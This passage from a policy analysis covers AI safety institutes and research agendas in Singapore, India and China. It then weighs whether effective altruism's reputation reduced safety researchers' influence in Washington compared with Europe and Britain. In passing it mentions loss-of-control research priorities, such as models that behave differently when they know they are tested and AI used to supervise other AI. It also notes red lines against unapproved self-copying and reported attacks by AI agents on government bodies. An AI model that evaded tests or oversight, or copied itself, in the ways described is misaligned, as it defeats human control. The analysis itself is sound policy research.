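Singapore has no frontier AI law and no leading developer, but it gives foreign safety researchers more opportunity than any other government in Asia. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute, under Lam Kwok Yan, a computer security specialist. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million. It has no power over companies. Much of its work concerns reliability, including joint tests with other institutes to see how well models' safeguards work in different languages.

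Singapore's bigger contribution to the study of catastrophic risk has been a meeting. On 26 April 2025 the government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss what AI safety research should do next. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which has contributors instead of signatories. It did not rank research problems from most to least important. It sorted them into three groups:

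- risk assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm could be
- development, which covers ways to build systems that do what their designers intend
- control, which means monitoring a system after release and stepping in when necessary

The Singapore Consensus started from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of Britain's AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so most of its ideas came from outside Singapore.

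A second meeting followed in May 2026, with people from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth group, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also published ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

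The new edition lists several priorities on loss of control, including tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that undermine control, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. Another priority is to put guardrails on AI that can act by itself, using AI that cannot. At least this last priority closely matches the work of Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, and Bengio helped to write the list as a member of the steering committee.

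Several participants had EA ties. The steering committee included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and staff from both organisations shared the secretariat with Singapore's media and technology regulator. Contributors also came from GovAI, ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety. Others came from Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Japanese and Korean institutes. Bengio and colleagues note that everyone contributed as an individual.

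Singapore gave the researchers this much freedom on a subject where it has little to lose. The consensus leaves out policy research and concentrates on work that competitors can share without losing an advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information about air safety. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them, which a list of research priorities does not supply. The most visible result of the 2025 edition is that a second edition followed in 2026, and it is hard to tell whether either edition changed any funder's or company's spending.

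### India

India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) describes a "hub-and-spoke" model that connects universities, startups, companies and government bodies. Indian policy experts had wanted an institute different from Britain's. Chaudhuri (2024) had already sketched an "India way" in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* after discussions with industry and government.

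Safety is a low priority in the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The original plan set aside about ₹20 crore (about $2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2% of a five-year total of more than ₹10,000 crore. The mission has spent well below the plan. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and allotted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India’s AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* reports that computing power takes more than 40% of the mission's spending and that funding for governance remains limited.

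The institute has no regulatory powers, and in November 2025 the government decided that existing laws were enough for now. The government's announcement of the institute did not mention the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. The Delhi summit of February 2026 had similar priorities. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists the summit's working groups, which covered subjects such as inclusion and social good.

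This is a reasonable choice for a country that does not build frontier models. An Indian official may care more about whether a chatbot gives farmers good advice in Marathi than about whether a Californian lab can contain its agents. Safety researchers got some access through the summit and the minister's foreword to Bengio's report, but they have had little effect on what the institute does.

### China's institute

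The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing organisations, debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, and two government-affiliated think tanks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

The fullest account, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews. It found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. The association's main job was to represent China abroad, and its website was only in English. Some members test models themselves, but the association had no apparent role in testing and no power over developers. Its name also varies with the audience, putting "safety" before "development"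 in English and after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA nevertheless paid more attention to catastrophic risks than the Indian and French institutes that started around the same time. A document from its launch called for warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The people behind it are also well connected. Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association and said it had government support. Singer and colleagues found her claim credible but could not establish which part of the government had given the support. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

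### The scientists' dialogues and Concordia AI

Yao and Xue had been meeting foreign safety researchers for some time. In October 2023 Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The first meeting was in Oxford, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The forum grew out of FAR.AI, a Californian research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, so the dialogues are linked to EA.

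At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. CnAISDA's launch document also included a call for agreement on red lines, and institutes led by Yao and Xue hosted the launch. This is fairly good evidence that the dialogues helped shape China's institute, or at least that the same people shaped both.

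The statement from the London meeting in April 2026 was mostly about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in both languages. The scientists expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments for a legal agreement requiring tests before release, since voluntary promises were not enough. They mentioned loss of control only near the end, as one of the future risks. These statements commit the scientists who sign them, not the Chinese government.

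Concordia AI, Tse's organisation in Beijing, connects many of these people. One of its staff helped write the first full International AI Safety Report, and another was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Concordia AI also holds a safety forum at the Shanghai conference and runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

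That newsletter is also one of the main English-language sources on AI safety in China, so outsiders often judge Concordia AI's success by evidence it selected itself. Guest, one of the three writers who studied CnAISDA, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began inside Rethink Priorities. Both accounts are useful, but people who hope safety ideas will spread in China may notice the successes first.

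### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

Official documents now treat loss of control more seriously. TC260, a committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. China Daily reported that the second version added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The third came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says the committee organised state research bodies, scientific institutes and companies to draft it.

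TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development might outpace people's ability to predict and control it. Safety researchers give very similar warnings. But on the next page, the framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the first priority.

In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is guidance rather than law, though regulators can use it to judge companies. The Carnegie Endowment thought the previous version might indicate which technical standards, and possibly regulations, would come next.

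In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of encouraging statements compiled by MIRI, which wants an international agreement. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that he used the term as safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

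Scientists speak more plainly. At the same conference two years earlier, Yao had said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". No Chinese leader has said anything similar in public, and not all state experts share his urgency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety tests in February 2026.

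Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that Chinese regulators still care mainly about information security and politically sensitive content, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress. The new framework is compatible with this finding, because China enforces its content rules but only recommends the framework. China's binding rules on generative AI have required safety assessments since 2023, but Singer and colleagues describe these assessments as focused mostly on political content.

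Companies' conduct shows some signs of change. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed domestic safety commitments modelled on those companies made in Seoul in 2024. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and limits on the hacking abilities of another, Kimi. Fear of cyberattacks, or of how the US government would respond to them, could explain both measures just as well as safety researchers' arguments could.

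### Foreign ideas or domestic reasons?

The ratings below cover everyone who works on severe risks from advanced AI, including Chinese scientists with no EA tie.

| Country | Access | Text | Force | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Moderate, and growing | Low: mostly guides on reliability | None | None visible |
| South Korea | Moderate | Moderate: duties for very large models | Weak: high threshold, small fines | Too early to tell |
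| Singapore | High | High, but only on research | None | None visible |
| India | Low | Low | None | None visible |
| China | High for a few senior scientists | Moderate: frameworks and a speech by Xi | Very weak: binding rules mostly target content | Slight |

One explanation for this pattern is that international researchers with EA ties brought the ideas to Asia. This fits Singapore best, where such people helped run the meeting and write the text. It would also explain why Singapore and China, where FLI, Concordia AI or the dialogues have been most active, discuss loss of control more than Japan and India do. But governments choose whom to invite, and a government that already wanted to take part in international talks on frontier AI would have welcomed these groups.

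The other explanation is that governments had their own reasons and listened to their own scientists. This fits Japan and India well, since both treat safety mainly as a way to get people to use AI. It partly fits South Korea, whose law promotes its own industry but also includes a threshold that probably came from America.

Judging by the dates, China's interest in AI safety probably began domestically. Fu Ying led work on principles for safe and controllable AI in 2019. In 2021, two years before the dialogues began, an advisory body under Xue Lan called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Foreign contact still seems to have mattered. Singer and colleagues argue that the Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction risk made AI safety a respectable policy subject in China, and that Britain's and America's institutes gave Chinese scientists models to copy.

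Foreign researchers have kept making their case in China. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip there in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control, shortly before Donald Trump met Xi. But the trip cannot have introduced Xi to the idea, because he had warned the party leadership in January about losing control of new technologies. The World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government backs, has also given foreigners formal roles. Its *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a tie to effective altruism and now chairs the EU's scientific panel.

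Most likely, Chinese scientists who were already worried gained allies, vocabulary and status from abroad, and the government backed them when this suited its diplomacy. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, also attributes the government's interest to the progress of Chinese models. Officials could treat the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, but Chinese models are now close to the frontier. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, during the week of Xi's speech.

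## Can reputation explain the differences between these places?

By late 2026 the EU could fine AI companies for mismanaging systemic risks, and Britain's prime minister was quoting AISI's warnings in Parliament. American federal officials, meanwhile, were attacking people who shared these worries by calling them effective altruists. EA's bad reputation probably contributed to this difference by making some American officials less willing to listen to safety researchers, but the location of the leading AI companies and the party in power explain more of it.

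### The argument and its premises

The argument from reputation has three premises:

1. EA stigma was weaker abroad than in the United States.
2. Safety researchers' influence lasted better abroad after the scandals.
3. Nothing else that differed between the places explains the gap.

If all three are true, stigma reduced safety researchers' influence in America. If any of them is false, stigma may still have reduced it, but the comparison doesn't show that.

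Stigma was clearly weaker abroad in one respect, because the United States was the only country whose national government used the EA label as an attack, mainly in September 2026. Before then the contrast was smaller, because journalists in London and Brussels were writing about EA ties at about the same time as those in Washington. Some people in Britain also disliked EA well before FTX collapsed. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026), one of the movement's harshest critics, recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that EA "is the devil". One remembered remark proves little, but it came from inside the field, in a country where researchers with EA ties later did well.

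Stigma is also hard to measure. The most visible evidence is public attacks, and opponents had more to gain from attacking SB 1047 than the International AI Safety Report. If ambitious proposals attract attacks, stigma will look worst where safety researchers asked for the most, even if officials everywhere think equally badly of EA. The attacks would then be partly a result of the political fight rather than the reason safety researchers lost it.

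It may also be misleading to say that influence lasted better abroad, because it mostly grew there from very little. In 2022 Britain had no AI safety institute and the EU had no code of practice for AI. Influence also grew in California and New York, so whether the United States fell behind depends on which Americans and which dates one counts.

### Do scandals hurt allied causes?

Research on charities suggests that reputation can explain the differences. *Spreading the News* studied non-profits that disclosed in their American tax filings that they had been defrauded. It found that donations fell afterwards, and fell further if the news media reported the fraud. Larger losses and vaguer disclosures worsened the fall, but only when the media covered the fraud. Donors were more forgiving when an organisation recovered more of the money and improved its governance.

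This supports the idea that salience matters, since a scandal did more damage when more people could hear about it. But the finding concerns donors to the organisation where the fraud happened. AI safety groups did not run FTX, so the more relevant question is whether people punish an innocent group that resembles a guilty one.

Some donors hold one charity's scandal against similar charities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen* describes a survey of more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada. Among donors who had cut or stopped their giving after learning of a harassment allegation, nearly 39% said they had also withheld a planned gift from another charity with a similar mission and a better reputation. That is a large spillover, but the figure is self-reported and covers only donors who had already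 reacted to an allegation. A scandal at a very well-known organisation may do more harm to others. The Chronicle's *Spillover Effect From Red Cross Scandals Stirs Concerns* (2015) made this point about the American Red Cross, whose troubles can affect how people see non-profits in general. Sam Bankman-Fried was famous enough to have had a similar effect.

The charity research makes a political spillover plausible, but it is a poor guide to the size of one because it studied donors, not people deciding on laws. A minister worried about dangerous AI can't find other people who know how to test for it as easily as a disgusted donor can find another cause. EA's largest funder also increased its spending on AI safety after the scandals.

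### Comparing changes over time

Safety researchers started from a different position in each place, so comparing their influence today would be misleading. Economists handle this problem with difference-in-differences, which compares changes. To test whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, an economist might take the change in employment in a state that raised its minimum wage and subtract the change in a neighbouring state that did not. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the states, and of any event, such as a recession, that affected both equally.

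For EA, the calculation would be:

effect of stigma = (change in influence in the United States) − (change in influence abroad)

A negative result means the United States fell behind. The release of ChatGPT made governments everywhere pay more attention to AI, so its effect should mostly cancel out.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that influence would have changed by the same amount in both places if the stigma had been equal. Economists usually test this assumption by checking whether the two places followed similar trends for several years beforehand. That is nearly impossible here, because few governments had any policy on frontier AI before 2023. The method also works best when an event affects only one place, but the FTX collapse and the OpenAI crisis were news everywhere and, at most, affected the United States more.

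The ratings below are rough judgements that illustrate the method. Each place earns one point for each level of influence (access, text, force and conduct), or half a point for partial success, up to a maximum of four. FTX collapsed only weeks before the end of 2022, and the OpenAI crisis happened only weeks before the end of 2023. Neither scandal had had much time to affect policy by the end of its year, so each year-end can serve as the "before" for that year's scandal.

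| End of | US federal government | California and New York | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5: a few advisers in Congress | 0: little interest in frontier AI | 1: some access, and some ideas in drafts of the AI Act | 0.5: some officials consult researchers |
| 2023 | 2.5: strong access and text, and a reporting duty in Biden's order | 0: SB 1047 is still to come | 1.5: the deal on the Act covers systemic risk | 2: posts in AISI, and the Bletchley declaration |
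| 2025 | 0.5: Trump has revoked the order, but some contacts in Congress remain | 2.5: strong access and text, and two signed laws not yet in effect | 2.5: the code is ready, but the Commission cannot yet issue fines | 2.5: companies also fix safeguards that AISI broke |
| 2026 | 1: some access, and some ideas in bills that have not passed | 3: California's law is in effect, with no clear change in conduct | 3.5: the Commission can issue fines, and OpenAI has reported a hack to it | 2.5: no change, since there is still no law |

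Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2026, the federal government's rating rose by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. The average for the EU and Britain rose by 2.25, from 0.75 to 3. The difference is 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75, so safety researchers gained much less influence in Washington than in the EU and Britain. The next table repeats the calculation for other dates, and for the two states instead of the federal government.

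| Period | Federal change minus change abroad | State change minus change abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| 2022 to 2026 | −1.75 | +0.75 |
| 2023 to 2025 | −2.75 | +1.75 |
| 2023 to 2026 | −2.75 | +1.75 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 0 | 0 |

A year after FTX collapsed, safety researchers had gained more influence in Washington than abroad. If the comparison starts at the end of 2023 instead, they lost a lot of influence in Washington relative to other countries. The gap between Washington and other countries didn't change during 2026, the year of the federal campaign against EA, but the campaign came late in the year and may not have had its full effect yet. Almost all of these results have the opposite sign for the two states.

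The result also depends on which ratings are used. Averaging the federal and state ratings moves the United States from 0.25 in 2022 to 2 in 2026 and shrinks the gap to −0.5. That remaining gap depends on the half points for conduct that the EU and Britain get in 2026. A stricter judge, who gave points for conduct only if a company delayed a release, would remove both half points and reduce the gap to zero. A judge who credited safety researchers with the American chip export controls of October 2022 would raise the federal starting point and make the later loss look bigger.

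The table omits Asia because nobody knows how familiar its officials are with EA. South Korea would score 0 in 2022 and 1.5 in 2026, for its institute and its weakly enforced duties on very large models. Adding it would only change the federal result for those years from −1.75 to −1.5. The scale is also arbitrary, since it gives a role in policy discussions as much weight as a legal duty.

The federal government lost two points between 2023 and 2025, the biggest loss in the table. Whether reputation explains the gap therefore depends mostly on what caused that loss.

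### What else differed?

The obvious cause of the fall is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden and revoked his order. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to do this because, it said, the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The platform did not mention EA. Industry also had strong allies in the new administration. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described a marriage of convenience between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley that had proved remarkably durable. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accused David Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit while he had extensive investments in AI. A comparison that ignores party control will therefore exaggerate the harm EA's reputation did.

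Party also doesn't explain everything that happened under Trump. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which makes EA an easy target for Republicans. If officials distrusted safety researchers partly because they associated them with left-wing effective altruists, their distrust reflected both partisanship and EA's reputation. Controlling for party would then also remove some of the effect of reputation.

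Private investment in AI in the United States was nearly $110 billion in 2024, more than five times Europe's total, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Strict rules therefore threaten more jobs and fortunes in the United States than in Europe, and American safety researchers would have faced stronger opposition even if nobody had heard of EA. Comparisons that ignore this difference also make EA's reputation look more harmful than it was.

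The EU's AI Act shows how local companies can influence regulation. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI through drafts, company papers and records of lobbying meetings. Until June 2023, European legislators resisted heavy lobbying by the big American companies. Then two smaller European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, joined the lobbying and worked closely with their own governments. France, Germany and Italy turned against strict rules. The deal of December 2023 kept limited duties for a few of the most powerful models and mostly encouraged self-regulation for the rest.

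Wang's explanation is that the European companies had better access to decision-makers, were more credible, and shared the EU's wish for technological independence. The thesis cannot rule out every other cause, but the timing fits. The OpenAI board crisis happened just before the December deal, so someone who compared only the periods before and after the crisis might wrongly blame EA for a retreat that Mistral had been working toward for months.

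The location of companies does not fully explain the differences between these places. California passed a frontier AI law even though most of the leading developers are based there, while Britain has far fewer and did not pass one.

**Existing law.** The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before either scandal and before ChatGPT. European safety researchers only had to get their concerns into a law that was already likely to pass, while Americans had to persuade legislators to start one. The Elcano Royal Institute adds that the Act could leave many harms, such as fraud and cyberattacks, largely to other European laws. These differences also make reputation seem more important than it was. Britain helps test this, because its government tolerated EA ties but had no AI bill under way when the scandals broke, and it still has no frontier AI law.

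**State capacity.** A government that can hire people who understand AI gives safety researchers more to do. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833 with just four inspectors (Narayan, 2026). AISI's ability to hire helped safety researchers in Britain for reasons unrelated to EA's reputation, which makes the effect of stigma look larger than it is. But the EU's AI Office struggled to hire, and the United States already had NIST and its national laboratories. Those American advantages would hide some of the effect of stigma. It is unclear which bias is larger.

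Because the United States is competing with China, American officials can argue that any delay will let China catch up. The argument is weaker in London or Brussels, because Britain and the EU have no lead to lose. The rivalry mostly makes reputation's effect look larger than it is, since it gave Washington a separate reason to reject safety rules. But it has also helped safety researchers at times, for example by increasing interest in export controls and in protecting model weights from foreign spies.

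Abroad, Yoshua Bengio and government scientists often made the case for AI safety, while in the United States, advocacy groups with EA funding were more prominent. If a Turing Award winner like Bengio is simply more persuasive, comparing these places exaggerates the harm from EA's reputation. But some groups may have put respected scientists forward to avoid the EA label. In that case, the comparison understates the harm, because the researchers kept their influence only by working around the stigma.

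Even an unusually credible messenger can be attacked as an effective altruist. Jacob Coxon was reportedly two months away from receiving his Anthropic shares when he resigned. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) granted that Coxon was technically skilled and seemed sincere, but argued that he was a "long-time AGI doomer" whose resignation was part of his EA network's media strategy.

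Most of these differences make EA's reputation look more harmful than it was, so its true effect is probably smaller than the federal figures in the example suggest, although nobody can say by how much.

### The places are not independent

A difference-in-differences calculation relies on the assumption that events in one place do not change the result in another, but these places are closely connected.

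Some of the same people and funders are active in several of these places. Bengio has had a role in the international report, the EU code, AISI and Singapore's research priorities, and Coefficient Giving has paid for work on both sides of the Atlantic. One talented researcher succeeding in three places is weaker evidence about those places than three different researchers each succeeding in one. A hostile American job market could also send good people to London or Brussels, which would raise the field's influence there and exaggerate the gap between the United States and everywhere else.

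The companies are also the same in all three places. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to California's law, have signed the EU code and let AISI test their models. A company will probably write one safety framework and use it for all three. If the framework improves, each government can claim credit, and adding up the claims would count the same change several times.

American pressure biases the comparison in the other direction. The United States threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and British ministers delayed their AI bill partly to stay close to Trump. If hostility in Washington also reduces safety researchers' influence in London, Britain can't show what would have happened without that hostility. The gap between America and other countries would then look smaller, and the comparison would understate how much influence researchers lost in America, whether because of EA's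 reputation or ordinary politics.

Ideas also spread between these places. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe should "pace the frontier", a phrase close to the title of the open letter that employees of American laboratories had signed in July. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who was unhappy to hear Dario Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". The speech was a success for safety researchers, but it is hard to count it as a separate European success because the people who worked out the message were mostly in California.

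With so much overlap, the EU, Britain and five Asian countries probably provide fewer than three independent tests, rather than seven.

### Paul Christiano in London and Washington

Comparing one person in two places avoids some of these problems. Paul Christiano had the same qualifications and EA ties when he joined Britain's AI taskforce in 2023 and the new American institute at NIST in 2024. The criticism in London came from outside the government, but in Washington some reportedly came from within the agency too.

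But the American objections were not only about EA. According to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*, one source said officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff, and the choice reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Scientists at an agency that prides itself on careful measurement might have resented such a process whoever the candidate was. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on weapons risks, but understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive about measuring hypothetical dangers.

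The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they were among the staff who had threatened to resign.

The jobs were different too. In London, Christiano was one of several advisers to a new team set up to study frontier AI. At NIST, he was to lead the technical work of an institute inside an agency with long-established methods and staff. The British appointment also came before the OpenAI crisis and the American one after it. Any of these differences could explain the rougher reception in the United States.

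Christiano got both jobs. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him head of AI safety alongside four other new leaders. One of them was Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist known for criticising the power of wealthy donors, so Raimondo was not filling the institute with effective altruists. The comparison suggests that EA ties may have made Christiano's arrival more unpleasant in Washington, but not that they changed the decision.

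### American states and the federal government

California and New York have passed AI safety laws and Congress has not, though all three deal with the same national press and most of the same lobbyists. If association with EA were decisive, safety researchers should have done worst in California, where people in the technology industry probably know EA better than almost anyone.

Comparing the two states with the federal government is a better test than comparing California with Brussels, because EA was about equally well known on both sides. But Democrats governed both states while Republicans held the White House and Congress, so party could also explain the difference. Republican governors helped defeat the Senate moratorium, so not all Republicans were hostile to state rules, but that fight was partly about states' rights. A Republican state that passed a strong frontier AI law despite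 attacks on EA would be more informative. Utah might have provided that test, but the White House opposed its transparency bill.

The state laws also do not rule out an effect of stigma. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and legislators may have removed some of the stronger provisions partly because they distrusted the people who wanted them. But the companies' objections are a simpler explanation, and no public evidence suggests that EA's reputation was needed to persuade anyone to remove them.

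### Four responses to the same alarm

In one week of September 2026, several governments had to react to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. The Trump administration's attacks on EA began on Monday 14 September.

China responded to the calls for a slowdown on the same day. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Chinese government does take some dangers of AI seriously. The weekend before, the minister of state security had published an essay on six main risks of AI, including threats to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

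Two days later, von der Leyen took the opposite position to Trump's. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, and promised to bring the leading American laboratories together to discuss the risks. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares and Jahangir that it was ironic for her to praise guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) described a mixed response from members of the European Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

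Britain's response was friendly but cautious. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported that Parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence, in the same week that Goertzel was presenting him as an EA operative. Coxon's silver medal for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad may have made MPs more curious about him. In his October speech, Narayan said the government took the warnings "extremely seriously" and would "legislate wherever necessary", but he did not announce a law on frontier AI.

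China's response is the most useful for judging EA's role, because its spokesperson rejected a slowdown in terms that Sacks might have used but did not mention EA. The two countries with the most advanced AI companies were hostile to the idea, while the EU and Britain, which had less to lose, were more welcoming. This pattern fits the location of companies and the rivalry between the United States and China better than it fits EA's reputation. The Trump administration would probably have rejected a slowdown even without EA to blame.

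The comparison is imperfect because British policy was already changing before the alarm. On 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament what the government was doing about the summer's incidents with AI agents. AISI had reported one of those incidents itself, so British officials did not need a whistleblower to learn that agents could behave unexpectedly. The United States had such incidents too. By early October, according to Breese, AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies there and in Australia and Canada.

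### Has any official said that EA ties changed a decision?

No official seems to have said in a public interview or document that reputation explains the differences. The closest evidence comes from the anonymous accounts from NIST, where Christiano got the job, and from the White House officials who advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump. Partisanship may explain the officials' advice just as well.

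This silence is weak evidence that EA ties never mattered, because officials have little reason to admit that they did. Confidential interviews with former staff of the White House, NIST and congressional offices could reveal more, especially if researchers asked the same questions in London and Brussels. Interviewers would need to ask about particular decisions, such as who was on a shortlist and why someone was removed from it, because an official can sincerely dislike EA and still hire an effective altruist.
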